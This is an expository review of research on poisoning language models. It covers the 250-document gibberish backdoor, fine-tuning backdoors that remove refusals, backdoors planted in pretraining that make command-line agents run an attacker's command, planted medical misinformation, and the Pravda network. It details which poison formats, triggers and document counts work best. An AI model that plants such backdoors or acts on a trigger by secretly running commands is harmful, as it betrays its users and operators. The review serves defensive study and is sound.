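The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated in 2022 to be best for a fixed computing budget. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, which made 12 combinations of model size and document count. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, with the same three document counts, for another 12. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds.

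The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They couldn't have tested a backdoor that removes refusals at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

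perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)]

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that a model gives each one. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 openings of ordinary documents with and without the trigger, then subtracted the average perplexity without the trigger from the average with it. They judged a rise of 50 to be noticeable damage.

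The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The last column of the table gives approximate rises at the end of training, read from charts Anthropic published.

| Weights | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents (share of tokens) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
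| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The poison rate was about 22 times lower in the largest model's training data than in the smallest's, but the attack was no weaker. With 500 documents, all four models ended with a rise of roughly 355 to 460. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's training tokens, as earlier experiments assumed, the attack would have required 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

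These figures are averages over prompts, not attack success rates, so they don't show how many of the 300 triggered continuations were gibberish.

The number of poisoned documents needed could stay constant because two effects cancel out, with more clean text diluting the poison and larger models learning more from each example. Runs on half and double the usual amount of text help to separate these effects because they keep the model size fixed. The model with 600 million weights began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The model with 2 billion weights did so after about 100 to 200. Dilution therefore seems to be weak, at least over a fourfold range of clean text.

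The team tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so 250 is not a measured threshold. In the two largest models, perplexity started to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so 150 might have been enough.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for the much longer training that is now common. These runs used at most 40 tokens per weight, while Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be about 840 per weight for a model with 7 billion weights.

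### Language switching and crowded batches

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so the team ran further tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open model from 2023. Its developers had published copies of the model saved at many points during training, and the team could resume training from any of them. Here the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a more specific change than producing gibberish because the model still has to write sensible text, and the team could report an attack success rate.

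In each training step, the program adjusts the model's weights once, after processing a batch of examples (1,024 for Pythia). The team resumed training from halfway through pretraining and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% of training examples. Attack success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and very little on the rate. The amount of earlier clean text also made little difference. The team took copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and close to the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

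Four such batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Part of the difference is probably due to putting many poisoned examples in the same batch. When the team tested batches that were 10%, 25% or 50% poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned examples at the higher percentages to be equally successful. They hypothesize that the model has to adjust its weights on poisoned data a certain number of times. Each batch produces one adjustment however many poisoned examples it contains, so the extra ones are partly wasted. A few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining corpus would rarely share a batch.

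An attacker probably gets more from 250 separate pages than from one page that is 250 times as long. The pieces of the long page might be crowded together in training, and filters like those for Olmo 3 remove very long pages. This seems to weaken one of Anthropic's arguments that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic thinks the number of examples was never the main limit on attackers, because someone who could guarantee a place for one poisoned page could simply make it longer.

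### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The team then poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data of two assistants from before 2025, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The backdoor made the assistant comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. To teach the assistant to refuse without the trigger, the team added an equal number of harmful requests that had no trigger and were refused. The rest of the data was harmless. For both assistants, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing Llama's dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

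They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The team fitted a formula to these results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *m* the poison count:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*m*)

Solving for the poison count gives

*m* = [log log(*n*/2) − log log(1/attack success rate)] / log(1/0.9)

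In the GPT-3.5 formula, dataset size appears only as the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number of poisoned examples by about five, whatever success rate the attacker wants. In the equivalent formula for Llama, the increase is about three. But the GPT-3.5 formula predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the number. The team also warns that quite different formulas could fit the same data.

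The required number of poisoned examples does depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and on the order of the data. Lowering the learning rate from the highest to the lowest setting raised the number needed for 80% success in GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of the training data, Llama was harder to poison after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. The team has no good explanation for this.

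The planted behaviour seems to matter even more. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, with a backdoor meant to make an agent secretly call a tool (ask for a program to be run). No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even when the 750 made up 49% of the dataset. Success became common from about 1,000. This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but the number needed was more than ten times that for the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

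The proportion of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden, because the agents learned from the clean examples when not to make the hidden call. Where poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models made the call on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. An attacker who adds more poisoned examples to make sure the backdoor works may therefore make it easier to detect.

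### Decay under clean training

A backdoor planted early in training works in the finished model only if it lasts through the rest of training. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The team compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

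In another run, the researchers inserted five poisoned batches shortly before the end of Pythia's pretraining schedule and used clean text for the last thousand or so steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps lowers it only about as much as going from 10 to 100.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that only resembled the trigger. These mistaken switches disappeared much faster than the backdoor did. A tester who doesn't know the trigger but happens to type something similar would then be less likely to discover the backdoor.

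*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026), which deals with models that many participants train together, assumes instead that each clean step removes a fixed proportion of the remaining attack success. In its model, a long enough run of clean steps removes the backdoor completely. If each step removed 0.1%, about 37% of the original success rate would remain after 1,000 steps and almost nothing after 10,000. Logarithmic decay leaves far more. If Pythia is typical, a developer who relied on the proportional model would stop the clean training too early.

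Clean fine-tuning was more effective. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. The team also tried what they call simulated alignment, training the model to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

This test was rather favourable to the defender, because the new examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to counter it, though ordinary post-training sometimes counters it anyway, as safety training does for a backdoor that removes refusals.

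### Whether 250 pages can corrupt any model

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* limits the finding of Souly and colleagues to the models that the team tested. People often repeat the finding as "250 web pages can corrupt any AI model", and some of the announcements encouraged this. Two Oxford members of the team, presenting the work, wrote that 250 documents can plant a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume".

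In the experiments, 250 poisoned documents in the training data made models of 600 million to 13 billion weights write gibberish after a trigger, before any post-training. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent, so it is misleading to say that the documents "corrupt" a model. Most web pages never reach the training data, so publishing 250 poisoned pages might not have this effect.

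The main limitation of the result is that the models were taught to produce gibberish, which is probably one of the easiest behaviors to teach. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers found it harder to create backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the result makes data theft more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated policy for sending data out.

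Souly and colleagues didn't put the 72 pretrained models through full post-training either, so they don't know whether users of a finished assistant would encounter the backdoor.

The 250-document experiments also included no model above 13 billion weights, and leading commercial models are probably much larger. Nothing in the results suggests that size offers protection. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, models of three sizes trained on the same amount of poison and clean text, and the attack succeeded more often in the larger ones. But the largest of those had only 4 billion weights, so it is still a guess that either result applies to the biggest models.

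The finding may also not carry over to false claims that have no trigger. Clean text never contains a secret trigger, so it doesn't contradict the poisoned examples. But other web text about a well-known company can contradict a false claim about it, so the poison rate could matter more for such claims.

### Theories of how poisoning scales

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 bear on why a constant count might be enough. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison harms a model's predictions of ordinary text. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights, varied the poison rate ε (a share of tokens), and measured

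Δ(ε) = perplexity of poisoned model on clean text / perplexity of clean model on the same text − 1

The damage followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, with a non-integer exponent *a*. This is odd because the simplest theory predicts *a* = 2. In that theory, a well-trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth bowl, where height represents its error on clean text. A little poison moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and its height increases with the square of that distance, so doubling the poison should quadruple the damage.

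Halder and colleagues get a fractional exponent by using a version of ridge regression, a standard way of estimating many coefficients at once while keeping them small. Each training example carries information about one coefficient. The probability that an example's strength exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*), so most examples are weak and a few are very strong. The method caps the influence of any one example at a level τ. Lowering the cap reduces the influence of poison but also discards information from the rare strong examples. The best cap therefore depends on the poison rate, and this dependence produces the fractional exponent.

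The exponent differs between two regimes. If the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of examples, each coefficient gets only a handful of examples. A single poisoned one then pushes its coefficient off by about τ, and the squared error is τ². The total damage from poison is about ετ², while the cap itself costs about τ^(−*q*). Setting the two equal gives τ = ε^(−1/(*q*+2)) and

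damage ∝ ε^(*q*/(*q*+2))

If the examples vastly outnumber the coefficients, every coefficient gets plenty of clean data and some poison. The poison shifts each one by only about ετ, and the cap shifts it by about τ^(−(*q*−1)). Setting these equal and squaring the result gives

damage ∝ ε^(2−2/*q*)

For *q* = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage by a factor of 10 when there is little data per coefficient, and by a factor of 100 when there is plenty.

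The paper's hypothesis is that training time acts as the cap in a real language model, since a short run leaves the slowest-learned features almost unlearned. In the paper's own models, the exponent drifted during training and also changed with model size.

The theory and the constant count can both be true, because Halder and colleagues measured damage to ordinary text and not the success of a backdoor. In the theory, if an attacker plants a fixed number of documents and the dataset grows, ε falls and so does the damage. If both results hold, the same 250 documents would still plant the backdoor in a larger dataset but would do less damage to the quality scores that developers monitor, so those scores would be less likely to reveal the attack. However, the theory may not apply at such low rates. Halder and colleagues used much more poison than Souly and colleagues, and warn that their power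 law might not extend to arbitrarily small amounts.

The scarce-data regime also offers a possible reason why the number of poisoned examples could matter. In that regime, a small number of poisoned examples spoils about the same number of coefficients, however large the model and dataset are, and clean data about other coefficients can't repair them. A trigger that never occurs in clean text is loosely analogous to a coefficient with no clean examples, though Halder and colleagues don't draw this analogy themselves.

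In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) cite the constant-count finding as their motivation and analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two groups. The attacker takes a fraction π of one group's training points, moves them a distance α (the trigger strength) in a chosen direction, and gives them the other group's label. If the neuron can only reweight fixed features, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2). If it can also learn a new feature, it learns to detect the trigger itself, and the strength needed scales only as π^(−1/4). An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many points then needs a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times. Feature learning also reduced the trigger strength needed in small networks trained on three standard image datasets.

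This explains why dilution might be weak, but it doesn't predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. From the smallest to the largest model in the 250-document experiments, the poison rate fell by a factor of 22, so the required trigger strength should have roughly doubled. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and saw no drop in the attack's success, possibly because an unusual phrase is already a far stronger trigger than the attack needs. In that case, the number needed would look constant over the range they tested but start to rise in much larger datasets. Pretraining runs with fainter triggers, or with far more clean text per model, could test this.

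## A backdoor from pretraining that survives into an agent

The 250-document experiments stopped before full post-training, so they don't show whether a backdoor from pretraining would still work in a finished assistant. The later stages might remove the backdoor, since they teach the model new behavior from data that outsiders can't easily reach.

### Two answers from 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that clean safety training didn't remove them. Souly and colleagues add that the larger models in that study were more likely to keep their backdoors. But Hubinger and colleagues added the backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues question whether a real attacker could get access at that stage.

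Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of tokens. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after this training: a backdoor that produced gibberish, a backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt (which may contain confidential instructions), and false claims planted without a trigger. The gibberish backdoor was the most robust. It worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts and survived when poison made up only 0.001% of tokens.

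The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. After post-training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although the trigger often made their text incoherent. The team suggests that the models may have had too little pretraining to learn such a complicated behaviour. So by the end of 2024 there was good evidence that a crude backdoor planted in pretraining could survive post-training, but little evidence about backdoors more useful to an attacker. The models tested were also small chat models that could not act on a computer.

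### From web text to a command-line agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of the open Qwen3 family. In the main runs, poison made up 0.1% of tokens, or about half a million short documents.

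Post-training used clean data and followed the same order as for Olmo 3. It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of terminal use, general conversation and safe answers. It then used DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with checkable solutions. The resulting agent answers a request with a command for the computer to run.

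The team wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing and stated that the trigger calls for the command. The imitation conversations marked turns in formats other than the developer's, because an outsider wouldn't know which format the developer uses.

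The team also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker has to deliver, for instance on a web page. The other was a type of file path normally found on one organisation's machines, so people there would supply the trigger themselves.

### How often the backdoor worked

Hu and colleagues had the agent answer each of about 1,000 triggered prompts 32 times, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. The table gives this measure for the prose poison after each stage, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the success rate for a single attempt.

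| Trigger | Weights | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Single attempt, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
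| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor may have been present after pretraining despite the low rates, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the team tested it. Supervised fine-tuning teaches that format, so nobody can calculate from these figures how much of the backdoor the fine-tuning removed.

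The averages combine runs that differed widely. The final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the ordinary trigger in the middle-sized model, and from 3.8% to 20.0% for the rare trigger in the largest model.

The gap between the two measures is also informative. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^32

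In the run that reached 20.0%, about 4% of single attempts succeeded, for which the formula predicts 73%. The successes must therefore have been concentrated on a minority of prompts, while most prompts never produced the command. This means an attacker gains more from reaching many different users and tasks than from repeating the same prompt.

The team searched the answers for the command but didn't run it. A second language model judged that nearly all the commands it checked would have worked as written (98.5% for the ordinary trigger and 93.7% for the rare one).

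### Prose against imitation conversations

The imitation conversations were much less effective. In the largest model, they ended at 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one, again counting one success in 32 attempts. A developer who tries to filter out poison by looking for text that resembles a chat transcript would therefore miss the stronger kind.

Hu and colleagues suggest that an imitation conversation teaches the model a way of responding, which clean conversations then overwrite, while a rule in prose teaches it something like a fact, which nothing in post-training contradicts. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and it can't be the full explanation because the gibberish backdoor of 2024 came from imitation conversations and survived very well.

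It is harder to say how much better the ordinary trigger works than the rare one, because the team tested them on different requests. Prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests for help setting up systems. Those with the rare trigger were routine jobs such as finding files or checking disks, and the team had excluded requests to download or install anything. An extra command is less out of place in a reply about setting up a machine, so the requests may explain some of the difference between 92.7% for the ordinary trigger and 10.5% for the rare one.

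### Tests without the trigger

After post-training, the poisoned agents never gave the attacker's command on a standard set of 300 terminal requests. On the routine jobs with the rare trigger removed, they gave it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Agents trained without poison never gave it, with or without a trigger, so the poison caused the behaviour.

These controls provide less evidence about the ordinary trigger. File paths that didn't occur in the poison worked almost as well as those that did (92.0% against 92.2% after supervised fine-tuning in the largest model), so the model had learned a general pattern. But the team reports no test that combined the same set-up requests with another organisation's paths. Such requests might also set off the backdoor, which would make it easier to discover.

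Ordinary capability tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. At the end of training, they gave exactly the expected command on 11.5% of the terminal requests, against 11.9% for the clean model. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent is about to do, for example by requiring a person to confirm risky commands. This works even if nobody knows the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the command.

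### Far fewer poisoned documents

The team repeated the experiment at lower poisoning rates to see how little poison was enough, using the prose poison, the rare trigger and the largest model. Limited resources allowed only one run at each rate.

| Poison rate (share of tokens) | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
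| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 documents, the agent gave the command for about 14 of the 1,000 prompts with the trigger and for none without it. The backdoor survived, but an attacker could hardly rely on it. The higher figure at the lowest rate is probably noise.

The team also trained five models, covering all three sizes, with only 250 poisoned documents each, and none of them gave the command after post-training. Souly and colleagues had found that 250 documents were enough to make models of different sizes produce gibberish, but that number wasn't enough for this behaviour. The documents were also much shorter than those Souly and colleagues used, about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, so these models had less poisoned text to learn from.

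### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Experiments that begin with a working backdoor show more clearly what each later stage does to it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who unknowingly builds a software agent on a backdoored model. This is model poisoning in NIST's terms, but the developer's later training is clean, as in the study by Hu and colleagues.

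Before clean supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor worked on all 100 triggered inputs. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion weights, respectively. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, so this last stage changed each rate by at most one percentage point. These rates come from single attempts. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), reinforcement learning also left a backdoor in coding agents essentially unchanged, but it restored most or all of the ordinary skill the agents had lost when the backdoor was added.

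Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor more than this. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean examples reduced a simple backdoor to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion weights and below 5% in one with 1 billion. Supervised fine-tuning will probably weaken a backdoor, and sometimes remove it entirely, while reinforcement learning will probably leave whatever remains. This may be because reinforcement learning can only discourage what the model does during training, and without the trigger the model never gives the attacker's command.

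### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

Hu and colleagues conclude that the attack grows stronger with model size, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. But Graf and colleagues, who used poisoned comments, found that larger models kept a smaller share of the effect after supervised fine-tuning.

The most obvious difference is that the comments had no trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, including questions about the brands in the comments, but may not affect a backdoor. If larger models adapt more fully to the fine-tuning data, they could lose a general preference and still keep a backdoor.

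The form of the poison may also matter. The comments consisted of questions and answers, even in the version without speaker labels, so they were closer to the imitation conversations than to the prose rules. For the ordinary trigger, the backdoor from imitation conversations ended at only 0.0%, 0.3% and 3.2% from the smallest model to the largest. The question-and-answer form could therefore explain why so little of the comment poison survived, but not why less survived in larger models, since the figures for imitation conversations rise with model size.

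The findings conflict partly because the two teams measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the preference before and after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues looked only at the final result. At the lowest poison rate for comments, the final shift was slightly bigger in the largest model than in the smallest, but a smaller share of the preference survived because the largest model had picked up much more of it in pretraining. At the highest rate, however, the final shift was also smaller in the largest model, so the difference in measurement doesn't fully explain the conflict.

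The models also differed in size and in the amount of training text per weight. Those trained on comments were mostly smaller and had about 40 tokens per weight. All the agents were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 167 per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The agents also went through DPO and reinforcement learning, but those stages changed the results too little to be a likely explanation.

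The trigger and the form of the poison seem the best candidates. One could check by training the same models on a brand preference stated in prose, once with a trigger and once without.

Even among backdoors, the effect of model size is less regular than the main results suggest. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the agent with 1.7 billion weights reached 20.8% and the one with 4 billion only 0.8%. The smaller model had less clean text (40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion), and each figure comes from a single run, but the effect of size is opposite to that in the main results, and the gap is larger than any between model sizes for this trigger in the main runs. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models repeated more of their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models learned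 harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster on average, but that the larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 seemed less susceptible.

A developer therefore has no good reason to count on size for protection, but the prediction for the largest commercial models rests on tests of three much smaller sizes. Those models also go through much more post-training than the experiment's 200 terminal tasks, and often through a midtraining stage, which the experiment left out. Hu and colleagues say they don't know how poison would fare under that training. Their backdoor also reproduces one fixed command, and they leave open whether pretraining poison could plant an action that adapts to the machine the agent is working on.

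## False claims planted for models to learn

A false claim about a vaccine that is planted without a secret trigger has to compete with all the accurate information about vaccines in the same corpus. The false claims that Zhang and colleagues planted in 2024 still survived post-training, but most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in comments did not.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

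In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested false medical claims that could injure someone. They altered copies of The Pile, a public corpus that includes medical papers from PubMed and has been used by many developers to train language models. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile mentions these 60 topics more than 14 million times. The team had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours.

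In the first experiments, researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one field with false articles. New Scientist's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI* reports that they trained six models similar in design to GPT-3 on the altered corpora and gave 5,400 samples of the models' writing to medical experts to review. The poisoned models produced more harmful text, both on the topics the team had targeted and on medical topics that the false articles hadn't covered. The models therefore seem to have learned something broader than a list of false statements, perhaps a careless way of writing about medicine.

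The team then looked for the smallest amount of poison that still had an effect, this time using false claims about vaccines. Ars Technica's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of training tokens were replaced, and more than 7% did when 0.001% were replaced. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as giving a 4.8% increase in harmful content for one million poisoned tokens out of 100 billion. The 7% and 4.8% figures needn't conflict, since the first is a share of answers and the second is an increase over clean models.

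Tangermann's headline also calls the whole model "compromised", which is too strong for an effect of this size. The statistical evidence at the lowest rate is modest too. Carew, who summarised the study for doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that if the poison did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 26 experiments. He adds that the team used only one training corpus.

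The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Alber and colleagues calculated that the same attack on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That calculation keeps the poison at 0.001% of training tokens. If success depends on the number of poisoned articles rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for attacks that make a model produce gibberish, 2,000 articles might be enough for Llama 2 as well. The vaccine experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share matters.

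The price also covers only the writing. The team edited its own copy of the corpus, so every false article was guaranteed to be included. On the real web, filters like those for Olmo 3 discard most pages, so an attacker would have to publish far more than 2,000 articles. The team poisoned only models it had trained itself, although NYU Langone, the hospital where the senior researcher works, describes the study as injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2.

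### Why medical exams missed the damage

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Their abstract does not explain why, but two explanations seem likely.

Medical benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice exam questions covering all of medicine. Few questions concern any one topic, so a model could be wrong about vaccines and still score almost as well. Choosing the best of four answers is also a different task from writing a paragraph of advice, and the experts found the errors in what the models wrote.

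The exams may also have missed the poisoning partly because the models were too weak, since a small model that is mostly guessing has few marks to lose. Weakness can't be the full explanation, because *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in *Nature Communications*, reports the same result for GPT-4o, a far stronger model from 2024. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on poisoned medical data rather than pretrained on it, but it still scored close to clean versions on three medical benchmarks.

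A developer could write test questions about the poisoned topic, but would have to know which topic to test. Attempts to repair the models by changing the prompt or training them further on instructions didn't help.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues instead proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between medical concepts, for example that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer, works out what relationship the answer claims between them, and looks for it in the graph. If a model wrote that metformin treats pneumonia, the program should find no such link and flag the sentence.

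The program caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (recall, *R*) with the share of flagged content that really was harmful (precision, *P*), was 85.7%:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Solving for *P* gives about 80%. For every 1,000 harmful passages, the program would catch 919, miss 81, and wrongly flag about 226 harmless ones. A hospital could probably accept this if the program only asks a doctor to look again, but less easily if it blocks the answer.

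The check works on any model and doesn't depend on how an error arose, so it should also catch mistakes that the model made up without any poisoning. NYU Langone says it runs on ordinary consumer hardware in nearly real time. But the check doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the same model and runs it without the check still gets the false claims, as does a developer who trains another model on its answers.

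It also presumably has trouble with errors that can't be expressed as a link between two named things, such as a missing warning or advice that is right for most patients but wrong for a particular one. New treatments are a problem too, until someone adds them to the graph. Medicine is also unusual in having such a database. Nobody maintains an agreed list of true relationships for current affairs, the subject of most attempts to plant false claims on the live web.

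### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a set of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has 150 sites, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports more than 190. The sites copy everything they publish from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and in 2024 they published 3.6 million articles.

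The sites have few readers. The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. Because the sites publish so much for so few people, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suspected that the intended audience was software. The group called this "LLM grooming", meaning flooding the web with a story so that language models will repeat it. Its researchers were cautious about motive. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes them as writing only of a "potential intent".

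The evidence of intent is stronger for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under US, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg examined 73 leaked documents dated between May 2023 and April 2026. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* relays that one plan called for about 200,000 web pages for Germany, meant to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. The plan shows that the agency wanted to influence chatbots, but not that it succeeded.

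### Whether chatbots learned the claims or looked them up

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Moscow-based network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time.

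The audit doesn't show that the network had got into training data, though many people took it as proof. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* cites the audit and states flatly that developers' training data now includes the network's content. But seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, and a chatbot that links to a particular news article has almost certainly just fetched it. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves write that the network is infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". The audit doesn't show where the claims in answers without a citation came from, and since the network copies everything, they may have come from another source.

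Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They ran their own test on 22 April 2025 with ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They put 13 questions to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four of the 416 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support the claim.

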